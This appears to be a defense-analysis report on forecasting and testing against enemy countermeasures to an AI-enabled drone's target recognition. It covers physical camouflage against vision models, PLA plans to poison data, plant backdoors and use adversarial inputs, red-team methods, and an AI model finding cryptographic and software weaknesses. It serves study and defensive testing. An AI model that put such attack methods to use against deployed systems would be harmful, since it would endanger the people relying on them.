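A weapon can meet an enemy outside its bound because analysts did not foresee the threat, because they foresaw it but the enemy changed faster than the weapon could, or because they gave a usable warning and the people who received it did not act. In the drone's case, the VOLT report might omit plywood. It might include plywood but estimate that a brigade needs 60 days to fit new covers when it needs ten. Or it might get both right, and the test planners might drop plywood from the trial to save money.

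Judging from public sources, nobody seems to have foreseen that the al-Husayn missile would break up as it came down. The missile, its range and its likely targets were well known, but crews seem to have learned only during the war that it would arrive in pieces. More frequent updates to threat assessments would have helped little before 1991 unless someone had watched one of the missiles come down and reported it. Engineers could have guarded against the break-up without predicting it, by designing for targets that behave unexpectedly.

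Excalibur is mainly a case of an enemy who moved too fast. The forecast that the enemy would jam GPS had been correct for years, but it didn't include how quickly the enemy would adapt. Opponents needed weeks or months to adjust their electronics, while the shell's take years to replace. Excalibur is also partly a case of the third failure, warning without action, because M-code arrived slowly even though Congress and the Pentagon had identified it as the remedy long before. It is hard to say how much a faster program would have helped, because M-code resists jamming but is not immune to it. The clearest American example of this third failure is probably the Pentagon's slow purchase of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq.

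Sorting real failures this way takes some care, because an investigator with enough documents can nearly always find one that mentions the threat and then declare that the agencies foresaw it. A fairer standard is whether the assessment gave a designer enough to act on, such as how likely the threat was, how soon it could appear and how strong it could be. Outsiders can seldom apply that standard to classified assessments. The officials who can read them may have an interest in the answer, since a program office looks worse for ignoring a warning than for being surprised.

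### The missile gap and the price of overestimates

Analysts can also set the bound too high, as US agencies did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. That December, they estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The Soviets had four in 1961, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by former CIA analyst Garthoff. Air Force intelligence went further and in June 1961 still expected up to 1,450 by mid-1966. The Soviet force leveled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

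The earlier forecasts had been close to correct. Between 1954 and early 1957, analysts expected the first Soviet missile units to be ready in 1960 or 1961. After Sputnik and the first Soviet test of an intercontinental missile, they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. They had little direct information about how many missiles the Soviets were building, so they relied on assumptions that leaned toward the worst case. Satellite photographs largely resolved this uncertainty in 1961.

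Garthoff explains that assuming the worst case seemed prudent because analysts believed an underestimate could lead to defeat in war, while an overestimate would only lead to buying more defense than necessary. This reasoning is persuasive for nuclear missiles, where one mistake could destroy a country, but much less so for an ordinary weapon that the army buys with a fixed budget.

Suppose the army has $60 million for drones. A $20,000 drone misses 3 percent of tanks when the enemy uses nets and 90 percent when the enemy uses good plywood covers. A $60,000 drone with an extra sensor misses 3 percent in both cases. The army can buy 3,000 cheap drones, which would hit about 2,910 tanks behind nets but only 300 behind plywood, or 1,000 expensive ones, which would hit 970 either way. With these invented figures, the expensive drone is the better purchase only if the chance of plywood is above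 about 74 percent. If an analyst thinks the chance is one in three but reports plywood as certain out of caution, the army would buy the expensive drones and lose about half of its expected hits.

An inflated bound can also draw attention away from the threat that is growing. American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles that could reach the United States but underestimated those aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought the Soviets wanted about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the force eventually reached 709. They made the same errors with bombers. They projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviets never fielded more than 150, not counting some tankers. They also expected about 700 medium bombers, but the real number was more than twice that.

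Garthoff attributes much of this to mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent has the same priorities as oneself. Americans cared most about attacks across oceans, but Soviet planners faced NATO nuclear forces close to their borders. The record therefore gives no simple rule for correcting forecasts. Halving every estimate to allow for exaggeration, for example, would have made the estimates of medium-range missiles even less accurate.

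An overestimate may even help create the threat it describes. Marchio cites Helene Boatner, who led the CIA's product evaluation staff in the 1980s. She thought that fear of a missile gap had led to a large American buildup, which spurred the Soviets to expand programs already under way. According to Garthoff, analysts in the 1950s almost never considered how American actions might change Soviet plans.

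### How a bound ages

Even an accurate bound becomes less reliable with time. Let p be the chance that the enemy exceeds it in any one year. If p is constant and the years are independent, the chance that the enemy has exceeded the bound within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the results for a slow-moving and a fast-moving threat. The rates are illustrative, not estimates for any real weapon. The last two columns give the average time, over ten years, that the enemy's real capability exceeds the written bound.

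| Chance of exceeding the bound each year | Within two years | Within ten years | Average time out of date, no updates | Average time out of date, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent | 2.2 years | 0.5 years |
| 20 percent | 36 percent | 89 percent | 6.0 years | 1.9 years |

The table shows why the two-year update rule for threat modules is worthwhile. For the fast threat, it cuts the time that designers and testers work from an outdated description by about two thirds. But the last column assumes that every update is correct and on time, and the Missile Defense Agency's long wait for new assessments shows that updates can be late. An update also changes only the document. If the army then needs three years to modify the weapon, soldiers will spend those years with a weapon known to be outdated.

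The independence assumption is doubtful, because threats tend to change in bursts. An enemy may alter nothing for eight years of peace and then change his camouflage every month of a war. Analysts may also not know which rate applies. Suppose they think 5 percent and 20 percent a year are equally likely. The chance of a breach within ten years is then about 65 percent, the average of 40 percent at the lower rate and 89 percent at the higher. If five years pass without a breach, the chance that the lower rate is correct rises from 50 percent to about 70 percent. This update assumes that the enemy uses each countermeasure as soon as he has it, but he may well be saving the best ones for the war.

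A bound with several parts is more likely to become outdated than any single part. The drone's threat entry has six lines. If each line independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming wrong in a given year, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 46 percent within two years and about 95 percent within ten. The true figures would be somewhat lower because the lines are linked, since an enemy who captures a drone gains knowledge and speed together.

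In wartime, threats change too quickly to measure in years. If an enemy has a 50 percent chance of finding an effective countermeasure in any six-week period, it has about a 94 percent chance of finding one within 24 weeks, which may be long before the next two-year update is due.

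## What is known about enemy counter-AI capability?

The drone's adversary bound will become outdated sooner if likely enemies already know how to defeat machine vision. Public evidence that they do varies widely in quality. Wartime use of a countermeasure shows that an army can carry it out, but not whether it works. A purchase request shows only that officials wanted something. A research paper shows that its authors understand a method, and an article on doctrine may show only what its author wants the army to do.

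Much public writing about AI as a military threat concerns the enemy's own use of AI, which is a separate problem from counter-AI capability. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC Research on AI-Enabled "Intercept Avoid" Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, for example, describes a proposal by scientists in Nanjing to use neural networks in missiles that maneuver in flight. A missile that dodges well is hard to hit whether or not the defender uses AI, whereas a counter-AI measure works only because the defender relies on an AI model. The measure itself may need no AI, as the plywood shows. The two problems overlap when an enemy uses AI to search for weaknesses in the defender's model.

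### Tires on Russian bombers

In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber with tires covering its wings and part of its fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Later pictures showed tires on other aircraft, including the Su-34 combat jet. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times, and Ukraine was starting to use missiles with infrared cameras that compare the scene ahead with stored images of the target. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that the Russians most likely wanted to keep the missiles from matching the aircraft to those images, though some observers thought the tires might protect the aircraft from explosions.

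The article relies on remarks in September 2024 by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. With tires on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." Moore was describing the effect on vision models in general and gave no test results or evidence of what Russian commanders intended, but The War Zone treated the remarks as official confirmation of Russia's purpose.

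Russia has not explained the tires, and their value in combat is still uncertain. The War Zone's earlier article *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* said their effectiveness was unknown and would depend on the weapon. The tires did not save the bombers in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's June 2025 attack with small drones launched from trucks near Russian air bases. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* attributes that failure to the way Ukraine carried out the attack, so the failure is weak evidence of how tires affect a missile's camera.

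Image matching also doesn't require machine learning, since older software can compare a picture with a stored template. The tires are therefore good evidence that an army will try to defeat automatic recognition with whatever materials it has at hand, but only indirect evidence about attacks on learned models.

Other measures are even more ambiguous. Russia has painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine, with a fake sail, at a naval base. Some warships in its Black Sea Fleet have new paint schemes that seem to serve a similar purpose. Ukraine has used more physical decoys than Russia has, according to The War Zone. A good decoy can fool a human pilot too, so its use doesn't show that anyone was thinking about AI. Tires on a wing, by contrast, would hardly stop a person from recognizing a bomber, so it is more likely that the crews were trying to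 fool a machine.

Moore's main concern was how slowly the US military responds to such changes. If developers need six months to retrain a model to recognize aircraft with tires, she warned, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. In the drone example, if retraining took 180 days instead of 21, the average miss rate would rise from about 26 percent to about 68 percent. If the enemy also needed only a day to change its covers, the rate would be almost 90 percent.

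### What China's military asks for

No comparable public case shows Chinese forces defeating an opponent's AI in combat, so the evidence on China starts with military purchasing. Much of it comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests it describes are for AI that China would use itself, for tasks such as finding submarines, combining data from many sensors and helping commanders make decisions.

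The requests that come closest to counter-AI are for electronic warfare tools. The PLA asked for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and for a library of jamming algorithms. These could cut the links that an American AI system depends on, but they would do the same to a system without AI. The PLA also asked for software that can recognize camouflaged personnel, which suggests that it expects its opponents to hide from its own machine vision.

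Probasco and colleagues caution that the requests don't show whether anyone produced a working system. Many involve small budgets and look like experiments, and the collection contains no classified documents. The collection may also miss some counter-AI purchases, because they counted a request as AI-related only if it supported the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. An order for camouflage nets would probably not qualify, even if the officer who placed it wanted to fool American vision models. The scarcity of counter-AI equipment in the collection is therefore weak evidence that the PLA isn't buying any.

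Chinese companies sell equipment that could be used to deceive military AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) lists one firm that offers camouflage against radar, infrared and visible-light sensors, and another that makes full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. A third sells software that automatically builds test cases to fool an AI model. It is marketed for defense, but an attacker could use the same method to find weaknesses in someone else's model. The companies' advertisements don't establish that the PLA has bought these products or that they work against American sensors.

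### Chinese research and doctrine

Chinese military writers are much more explicit than the purchase requests. In May 2025 the newspaper PLA Daily published a plan for defeating an opponent's AI by attacking its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Attacks on data would use junk data, corrupted examples, imitations of a vehicle's engine vibration, and coatings or emitters that make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms would use misleading inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power would include bombing or hacking data centers, or flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste capacity processing it.

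A 2024 study by PLA researchers, described by Defense One, includes backdoors and adversarial attacks in its list of ways to attack AI systems. The list overlaps heavily with the Pentagon's list of attacks for operational tests. American testers have therefore probably named the right kinds of attack, but neither list shows how well the PLA can carry them out.

CSET reviewed 58 journal articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020, and found concern that relying on AI would expose military systems to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a model to make mistakes. According to a commentary in Breaking Defense (2021), PLA officers have called data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of the American plan to link sensors and weapons across all the services.

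The commentary also found that China had been slow to protect itself. None of some 350 Chinese military contracts, probably those that Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), focused on secure datasets or resilient networks. Three years later, another CSET study found Chinese experts still worried about the trustworthiness and testing of their own military AI. These doubts may help the PLA attack foreign systems, because engineers who study why their own models fail also learn how American models might fail.

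Some PLA units have practiced deception in the field. In a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, the Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops and units. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real targets, and Blue's guns revealed their positions by firing at them. More than half of Blue's artillery units were "destroyed" before it realized its mistake. The details come from the winning commander, and it isn't clear how many of the errors were made by the AI and how many by people. Still, the exercise is stronger evidence than an article, because troops had to obtain the decoys, place them and time the trap.

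### What US intelligence publishes

American intelligence officials have probably written much more about enemy counter-AI capability than they have released. The March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) devotes a little over one of its 34 pages to AI. That section covers competition with China, advanced chips, and military uses of AI such as targeting and weapon design, but it doesn't mention attacks on American AI. It does warn that autonomy carries risks, but it treats them as a problem for careful engineering rather than as weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

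The previous year's assessment seems to have had a similar emphasis. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the two assessments and identifies three AI topics from 2025, all concerning what rivals do with their own AI: Russian deepfakes, Russia's use of AI on the battlefield (particularly against drones), and China's strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

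The gap in the 2026 text is odd because the agencies do forecast how rivals will react to other American systems. They expect adversaries to study plans for a new missile defense and shape their own missiles accordingly, and to spend the coming decade looking for ways to defeat large groups of satellites. Predicting that rivals will look for ways to fool AI-enabled weapons would hardly reveal more than these forecasts do. But the assessment focuses on the coming year, and the agencies offer policymakers more detail in classified settings, so the omission doesn't show that analysts have missed the problem.

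Its most useful passage for the drone's designers is about Ukraine. The agencies report that remotely operated and autonomous weapons have shortened the time armies take to adapt, and that both sides now devise measures and countermeasures "in the span of weeks." This supports a short adaptation time in the drone's threat entry, but the passage covers all kinds of countermeasures, and most are probably unrelated to machine vision.

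### Is there a counter-AI threat module?

The library of threat modules would be a better source, but it is classified. The most informative public source is DOT&E's account of TETRA, the office that connects intelligence analysts with testers.

In fiscal 2025 TETRA's staff researched 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and produced 19 reports. A jammer with AI might recognize an unfamiliar radar signal and choose its own response, while an older one would need a stored entry for that radar. The reports support models of such enemy jammers, test environments that adapt during a trial, ways to measure the results, faster reprogramming, and policies for testing AI-enabled systems. TETRA has combined the reports into a compendium for testers and intelligence analysts. Most of this work seems to concern jammers that use AI, so it would help testers whose radar faces one, but not the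 drone's testers, who need information about boards and paint.

TETRA also runs boards on radio-frequency and infrared threats, where specialists from intelligence, testing, industry and universities plan threat models and countermeasures together. It is still developing the first version of a similar board for AI. DOT&E does not say whether that board will cover enemy AI, attacks on American AI, or both.

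The closest public sign of counter-AI intelligence is a review of one program's VOLT report, a validated threat assessment. TETRA checked the report against evolving cyber threats and addressed vulnerabilities introduced by new technologies, including machine learning. But DOT&E describes this work as part of cybersecurity, which usually means attacks through networks rather than boards on a tank.

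DOT&E mentions no threat module on counter-AI. One may exist under a classified title, or analysts may have spread the subject across modules on camouflage, cyber attack and electronic warfare. Spreading it out would make the drone's VOLT report harder to write. The author of a camouflage module might describe all the enemy's nets and paint schemes without covering their effects on a vision model, and could reasonably assume that somebody else had covered them.

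### Why this capability is hard to forecast

Analysts can usually observe a conventional weapon during development. A new radar, for example, needs a factory and a test range, and it emits signals when switched on. Engineers can develop counter-AI in an ordinary office using published papers and free software, and the finished product may be a stack of boards. Seeing no activity is therefore weaker evidence that an enemy has no counter-AI program than that it has no new radar.

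Suppose an analyst gives even odds that an enemy is preparing a new radar, and the same odds that it is preparing covers against machine vision. If the radar program exists, analysts have an 80 percent chance of noticing a sign of it within a year. For the covers, the chance is only 20 percent. If a year passes with no sign of either, the probability of the radar program falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent, but that of the covers falls only to about 44 percent. An analyst who lowers both estimates to 17 percent will be far too confident that the covers don't exist.

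Development is also fast. Many of the PLA's AI requests allow three to six months for delivery. At that pace, Chinese engineers could finish four to eight consecutive projects between editions of a threat module.

Analysts may see a countermeasure and still be unable to tell whether it matters. To learn how boards on a tank affect the drone, someone has to run the drone's own model on pictures of the tank, and the intelligence center probably doesn't have a copy of that model. The tires had been visible for a year before Moore's remarks, and outsiders still had to infer what they were for.

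### What analysts can forecast

Analysts also have the advantage that enemy engineers rely largely on open research, which Americans can read just as easily. The PLA has published its own list of methods, and companies advertise the materials. From this, an analyst in 2027 could reasonably predict that tank crews facing machine vision will try to change their vehicles' outlines, though no one could predict the pattern.

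A physical attack also takes preparation. The army needs enough material to cover several hundred tanks, and the covers must let the crew see out and the turret turn. Commanders have to rehearse, and exercises like the one at Zhurihe attract publicity. Satellites can photograph the results, as they did at Engels-2.

Better sensors may force the enemy to do more of this visible work. In August 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 was no longer enough, because advanced algorithms would immediately identify it as fake. A convincing decoy would have to copy the aircraft's signature and the pattern of daily activity around it. Allvin was talking about American decoys, but an enemy who also needed fake fuel trucks and ground crews would give analysts more to notice.

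These advantages are smallest against the cheapest measures. An elaborate decoy program may leave years of evidence, but a commander with tires or plywood in a nearby warehouse can act overnight. So analysts may forecast fairly well what kinds of countermeasure an enemy will use and roughly how fast he can spread them, but they will probably get little warning of the particular one that works.

### Finding weaknesses with AI

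AI is also making weaknesses cheaper to find, so estimates based on how many skilled people an enemy employs may be too low. A recent example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for verifying that a message is authentic) designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, also credits the model with helping to find the weakness.

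The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. For a small version of the scheme, it cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

Several copies of the model worked together, reading the published research, trying out ideas and running computations to check them. Earlier researchers had proved that a hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not shown whether anyone could find it in HAWK. One copy dismissed the idea too early, and another made it work. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

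Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, notes that the attack applies known tools more thoroughly than before and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. Attacks on defended vision models also depend on fitting known methods to a particular defense. If an AI model can do the fitting, an army with few specialists could attempt it for $100,000, the price of five of the drones.

But HAWK was an unusually convenient target. Its designers had published every detail to invite attacks, and anyone can check the result because the code breaks a deliberately weakened version in a few hours. An enemy who has never captured the drone has no specification to study and can test a cover only by putting it on a tank and waiting for a drone. Checking can be slow even in mathematics. Mythos took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers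 then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

A captured drone would remove much of this difference. But ordinary optimization software can already search for patterns that defeat a model the adversary has, so AI might save him less effort there than it saved in the work on HAWK. AI could help him more with getting the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried it on. The drone's radio, its update system and the servers where the contractor keeps the model all run software, so Anthropic's results apply to them much more directly than to the camera.

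An enemy without a copy could still benefit from using AI to test ideas on a public vision model before trying them on tanks. In the drone's threat entry, one in ten of his covers worked, and he needed 20 covers and a month for an 82 percent chance of finding a good one. If the extra preparation made three in ten work, six covers would give him about the same chance, 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.9²)⁶, or 81 percent. He would need 12 drone passes, which would take nine days at 40 passes a month.

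Fitting the cover to the brigade still takes another month, and AI does little to speed up the carpentry. But the enemy's total time falls from 60 days to 39, below the 47-day threshold in the program's critical intelligence parameter, and the drone's average miss rate rises to about 33 percent. Analysts who estimate his speed by how fast his crews fit nets would see no change.

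## What can testers do when the assessment is missing, stale or too weak?

Suppose the drone is an urgent army purchase. Its only threat document is a ten-page paper by the program's own analyst, which covers jammers and air defenses but not attempts to fool machine vision. The trial is six weeks away, too soon for an intelligence center to assess that threat.

If the testers leave such attempts out and fly the drone only against bare tanks, they are still assuming that the enemy will do nothing to hide his tanks from it. Nobody made that forecast, and few analysts would endorse it. The testers have better options, though all of them cost money and none fully replaces the missing assessment.

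### Families of threats

The easiest option is to test against a kind of threat instead of a particular one. In its manual on survivability testing, DoD tells the group that prepares the mission-based risk assessment to consider "categories or families of threats" when the group lacks details of specific systems. For the drone, one family would be anything that changes a tank's outline, such as boards, sheet metal, wire cages, branches or hay bales, and the group wouldn't need to know which of these the enemy will choose.

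The U.S. Army has used a similar fallback for tactics. Its *Intelligence Support to Capability Development* (2007) let scenario writers use the doctrine of a generic opponent from Army field manuals when they had no intelligence on how a particular enemy fights. A generic opponent for machine vision could be a standard kit of covers, paints and decoys that any program could borrow. The kit would be a crude substitute for a specific enemy's methods, but it would be ready in six weeks.

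Testers also have to try enough members of the family. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in ten covers would defeat the drone, they must test 29 randomly chosen designs without a failure. That is still too few, because one in ten was the share of working covers in the drone's threat entry, and it gave the enemy an 82 percent chance of finding one within a month. To cut that chance to 20 percent, the share has to be below about 1.4 percent, and showing that takes about 220 designs. Building 220 plywood covers for one trial is impractical, but testers could draw most of them on a computer and build only the few that the model handles worst, provided they check that the drawn covers affect the model much as real ones do.

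DoD also wants survivability tests to find the thresholds up to which a system still works. Testers make the task harder until the drone fails, rather than checking only whether it beats a given enemy. Suppose covers hide 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of a tank's outline, and the drone misses 5, 12, 45 and 90 percent of the tanks, respectively. If the army can accept missing 30 percent of tanks, the drone is good enough until the covers hide about half of the outline.

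Testers can measure how well a system performs as more of a vehicle's outline is hidden, without any intelligence. If analysts later report that the enemy's new covers hide 70 percent of the outline, commanders can look up roughly what to expect without waiting for another trial. But the share hidden is only a rough guide, since one board above the gun barrel may reduce performance more than three on the hull. Testers should therefore try several designs at each level of coverage and report the worst result.

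### What is technically possible

Testers can also start from what an enemy could do, even if no one has seen him do it. In its 2007 regulation, the U.S. Army defined a "technologically feasible threat" as one that analysts may consider unlikely, but that is within existing capabilities and could affect an American system under development. Plywood covers fit that definition well. The Army also required threat reports to cover possible enemy responses to the new system, known as reactive threats, and foreign research on technologies that nobody yet expected to become weapons. The Department of Defense lists both reactive and technologically feasible threats in a catalogue of its business processes.

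These categories did not automatically become part of a test. Army testers had to base the enemy in their tests on the latest validated report, and could add to it only from other validated sources or by requesting new intelligence. The Army reissued the regulation in January 2019, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, so the 2007 wording is a precedent rather than a current rule.

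The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) offers a more recent version of the idea. The board, a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, found that the threat used to set a program's requirements often no longer matches the one in its operational test years later. It recommended basing requirements on physical limits, which change slowly. Engineers would handle faster-changing matters, such as how an enemy's sensors and decision software work, in later updates.

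This works well for jammers. Suppose analysts have seen a 1,000-watt jammer on an enemy truck, and engineers calculate that the same truck could power a 10,000-watt one. The stronger jammer would have the same effect from about 3.2 times as far away (√10). If the known jammer cuts the drone's radio link from 5 km, designers can expect any jammer that fits on that truck to cut it from up to 16 km. The estimate no longer holds if the enemy gets a bigger truck or a better antenna.

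Physics is less useful for bounding camouflage. A cover has to leave the tank usable, which limits how much the crew can hide, but an enormous number of patterns meet that condition.

The approach can also produce a threat that is technically feasible but implausible. An earlier edition of the regulation (U.S. Army, 1986) required threat reports to describe "plausible hostile developments" and not simply technological projections. That still seems right. Any industrial country could put a laser on one tank, but equipping 2,000 tanks takes a budget, a factory and several years. Testers who use a feasible threat should therefore ask how many of the weapons the enemy could have, and by when.

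### Red teams

A red team can look for weaknesses on paper before it goes to the test range. In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. In one case, experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

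That case concerned accidents, not attacks, but the same steps would work for the drone. The loss is that the tank survives, the unsafe action is that the drone does not dive, and one cause is that its model does not recognize the tank. Anyone who asks what could cause that recognition failure will think of boards and paint without help from intelligence. But the results depend heavily on who takes part, and the method gives no probabilities.

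On the range, the team should be free to try anything. Its result is then a minimum for what any enemy with at least as much knowledge, access, trials, materials and time could achieve. If a sergeant with wreckage, a stack of plywood and 40 drone passes can raise the miss rate to 60 percent, so can an enemy brigade with the same things. But if the sergeant also had a copy of the model, his result sets no minimum for an enemy who has only wreckage. The test report therefore has to list what the team was given.

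A red team's failure to find a weakness is much weaker evidence. Suppose the drone has a weakness that a team of this kind finds 40 percent of the time. Three teams would all miss it about 22 percent of the time (0.6³). Ten enemy brigades, each experimenting separately, would all miss it only about 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰), and any brigade that found it could tell the others. The real gap is probably wider, since red teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

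An unvalidated attack is hard to include in an operational test because DoD requires testers to represent validated courses of action. It would fit more easily into what the department calls a cooperative test, in which testers and the system's owner agree on the conditions and then try to defeat the system's protective features. Testers can run cooperative tests on components and prototypes, while the developers can still change the model easily.

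The Department of Defense also recommends red teams for weapons already in service. Its guidebook warns that this testing needs people and data analysis for as long as the weapon is in use, can disrupt a unit's normal work, and creates data that the army has to protect. Data security may be the most serious of these concerns for the drone, because an enemy spy would want to steal the best pattern a red team finds.

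### Margins

Engineers who distrust a forecast usually add a margin. If they knew how wrong similar forecasts had been, they could base the size of the margin on those errors. Suppose analysts' ten-year forecasts of jamming power had been too low by more than a factor of two in one case out of ten. A radio link that withstands twice the forecast power would then withstand the actual jamming about nine times in ten. Without a published record of such errors, engineers outside the intelligence agencies have to guess how much margin to add.

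The margin also shortens the drone's range. To withstand twice the jamming, the drone needs to receive a signal twice as strong from its operator. With the same transmitter, it can then fly only 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of the original distance, so a 20 km range becomes 14 km. A commander might well prefer the longer range and accept the risk.

A margin for camouflage is harder to define, because "twice as much plywood" means very little. Testers can instead give the red team more passes than the assessment allows the enemy. The drone's threat entry allows 40 passes a month, enough to try 20 covers twice each. With 80 passes, the team could try 40 covers. If one cover in 50 works, the extra passes raise the team's chance of finding one from about 28 percent to about 48 percent. A drone that survives the larger effort has some protection against an enemy who works harder than analysts expect,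 but no added protection against one who uses lasers.

The army can also gain a margin by recovering faster. If it cuts retraining from 21 days to 14, the enemy has to find and fit a new cover within about 31 days, instead of 47, to push the average miss rate above 30 percent. An enemy with a stolen copy of the model would need roughly 31 days. This margin works against covers, paint and any other disguise that developers can photograph and train on, including ones no analyst has thought of. To maintain it, the army has to keep developers and image collectors on staff through years of peace, when they may have little to do.

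### Stated limits and retests

The army can also field the drone with its limits written down, and test again when something puts them in doubt. The statement might read, "The drone recognizes tanks when at least half the outline is visible. It was tested against an enemy without a copy of the model. This statement is valid until March 2034." The U.S. Army had a similar date limit for threat reports in 2007. Each report's steering group set a date, printed on the cover, after which nobody could use the report for acquisition without consulting the intelligence center.

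DoD requires programs to plan how they will reevaluate survivability throughout a system's service, as both the system and the threat change. The program manager must keep test equipment and configuration records available for this. Later tests must address changes such as new threats, new tactics and recurring software releases, which presumably include retrained models. A retrained model should be retested because learning to recognize this month's covers may make it worse at recognizing last month's.

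For the drone, sensible triggers would be a warning that the enemy is close to breaching a critical intelligence parameter, the loss of an intact drone, a retrained model, and bad results in combat. The last trigger could work quickly. If the true miss rate is still 3 percent, the chance of four or more misses in 30 attacks is only about 1 percent, so four misses would be good grounds for an investigation. But a drone that overlooks a tank can't report the miss, so the army needs another observer to count misses. The Defense Science Board also recommends software that alerts operators when a model receives data unlike anything in its training. On the drone, this might flag a tank-sized object that the model can't classify.

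A careful retest could do more harm than the errors it catches would, because the enemy can use the time that retesting takes. Suppose independent testers need ten days to check each new version of the model before the army sends it out. The 21 days then become 31, and the average miss rate against an enemy who needs 60 days rises from about 26 percent to about 33 percent, which is above the limit. With a one-day automated check, the rate stays at about 26 percent.

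The Defense Science Board matches the test method to the speed of change. For software that recognizes major combat vehicles, it considers current test processes generally adequate because the vehicles and sensors change infrequently. For devices that counter roadside bombs, where the enemy adapts quickly and updates may be needed within days or hours, it recommends automated tests, with a tester reviewing the overall results. No human can check each change in electronic warfare systems that adapt in real time, so engineers have to set limits on the system's behavior and test those limits beforehand.

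The drone recognizes combat vehicles, so the board would apparently put it in the slow group. That is reasonable for the tanks themselves, which stay in service for decades. But if crews can change a tank's outline in weeks, the drone is more like the devices that counter roadside bombs.

Written limits also fail if soldiers have no alternative. The board uses the term "deviant simple trust" for cases where soldiers rely on a system they don't believe is trustworthy, for example because they have nothing else. A unit that faces tanks with only this drone will launch it even outside the written limits.

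### Advice and binding rules

As of the end of 2026, some of these practices are binding and others are advice. The DoD manual, in force since December 2024, covers families of threats, operating thresholds and repeated risk assessments. It took effect four months after the Defense Science Board's report, and both reflect the view that testing should continue after a weapon enters service.

The board also wanted permanent, funded threat teams under each program executive officer, an official who oversees a group of related programs. The teams would know the weapons well and evaluate new threats continuously with DIA and other agencies. If a threat exceeded what a program had planned for, officials would have to formally accept the risk or plan an upgrade. The closest equivalent in the manual is the threat working group that each program manager must set up, which covers only one program and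 ranks lower. The board's teams could save months, but they would also bring the choice of enemy closer to the people who build the weapon, which worried intelligence officials in the case of missile defense.

The Pentagon's two 2025 guidebooks are optional. In the February guidebook, the Department of Defense concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter the output, and there are too many possible conditions to cover, so evaluators can't easily generalize from particular tests. The department recommends starting tests earlier, continuing them throughout development, and adding mathematical proofs where possible.

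The Department of Defense is more candid about intelligence in its September guidebook. It acknowledges that data on how adversaries will behave in future wars are unavailable, that adversaries mislead American observers, and that intelligence data are "inherently uncertain." It warns that programs that rely on accurate data about the adversary may end up with ineffective systems.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives much of the credit for today's Air Force and Space Force to 75 years of rigorous testing. *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) describes the central recommendation as immediate and sustained investment in AI, including its test processes, workforce and digital infrastructure. Such investment would give testers more capacity, but they would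 still have to decide which enemy to portray. The recommendation is also so broad that it is hard to say when a department has met it.

### Should testers use threats that nobody has validated?

Some of these remedies conflict with the principle that only validated threats belong in a test. DOT&E's *Threat Representation Guidance 3.0* tells test agencies to "insist on current, validated threat assessments" for space systems. Without validation, a tester could always invent an enemy that defeats the system, and the program would pay for the delay and redesign. Officials also couldn't compare results across programs if each faced a different invented enemy. Validation protects testers too, because a program manager can't dismiss a DIA finding as easily as an engineer's worry about plywood.

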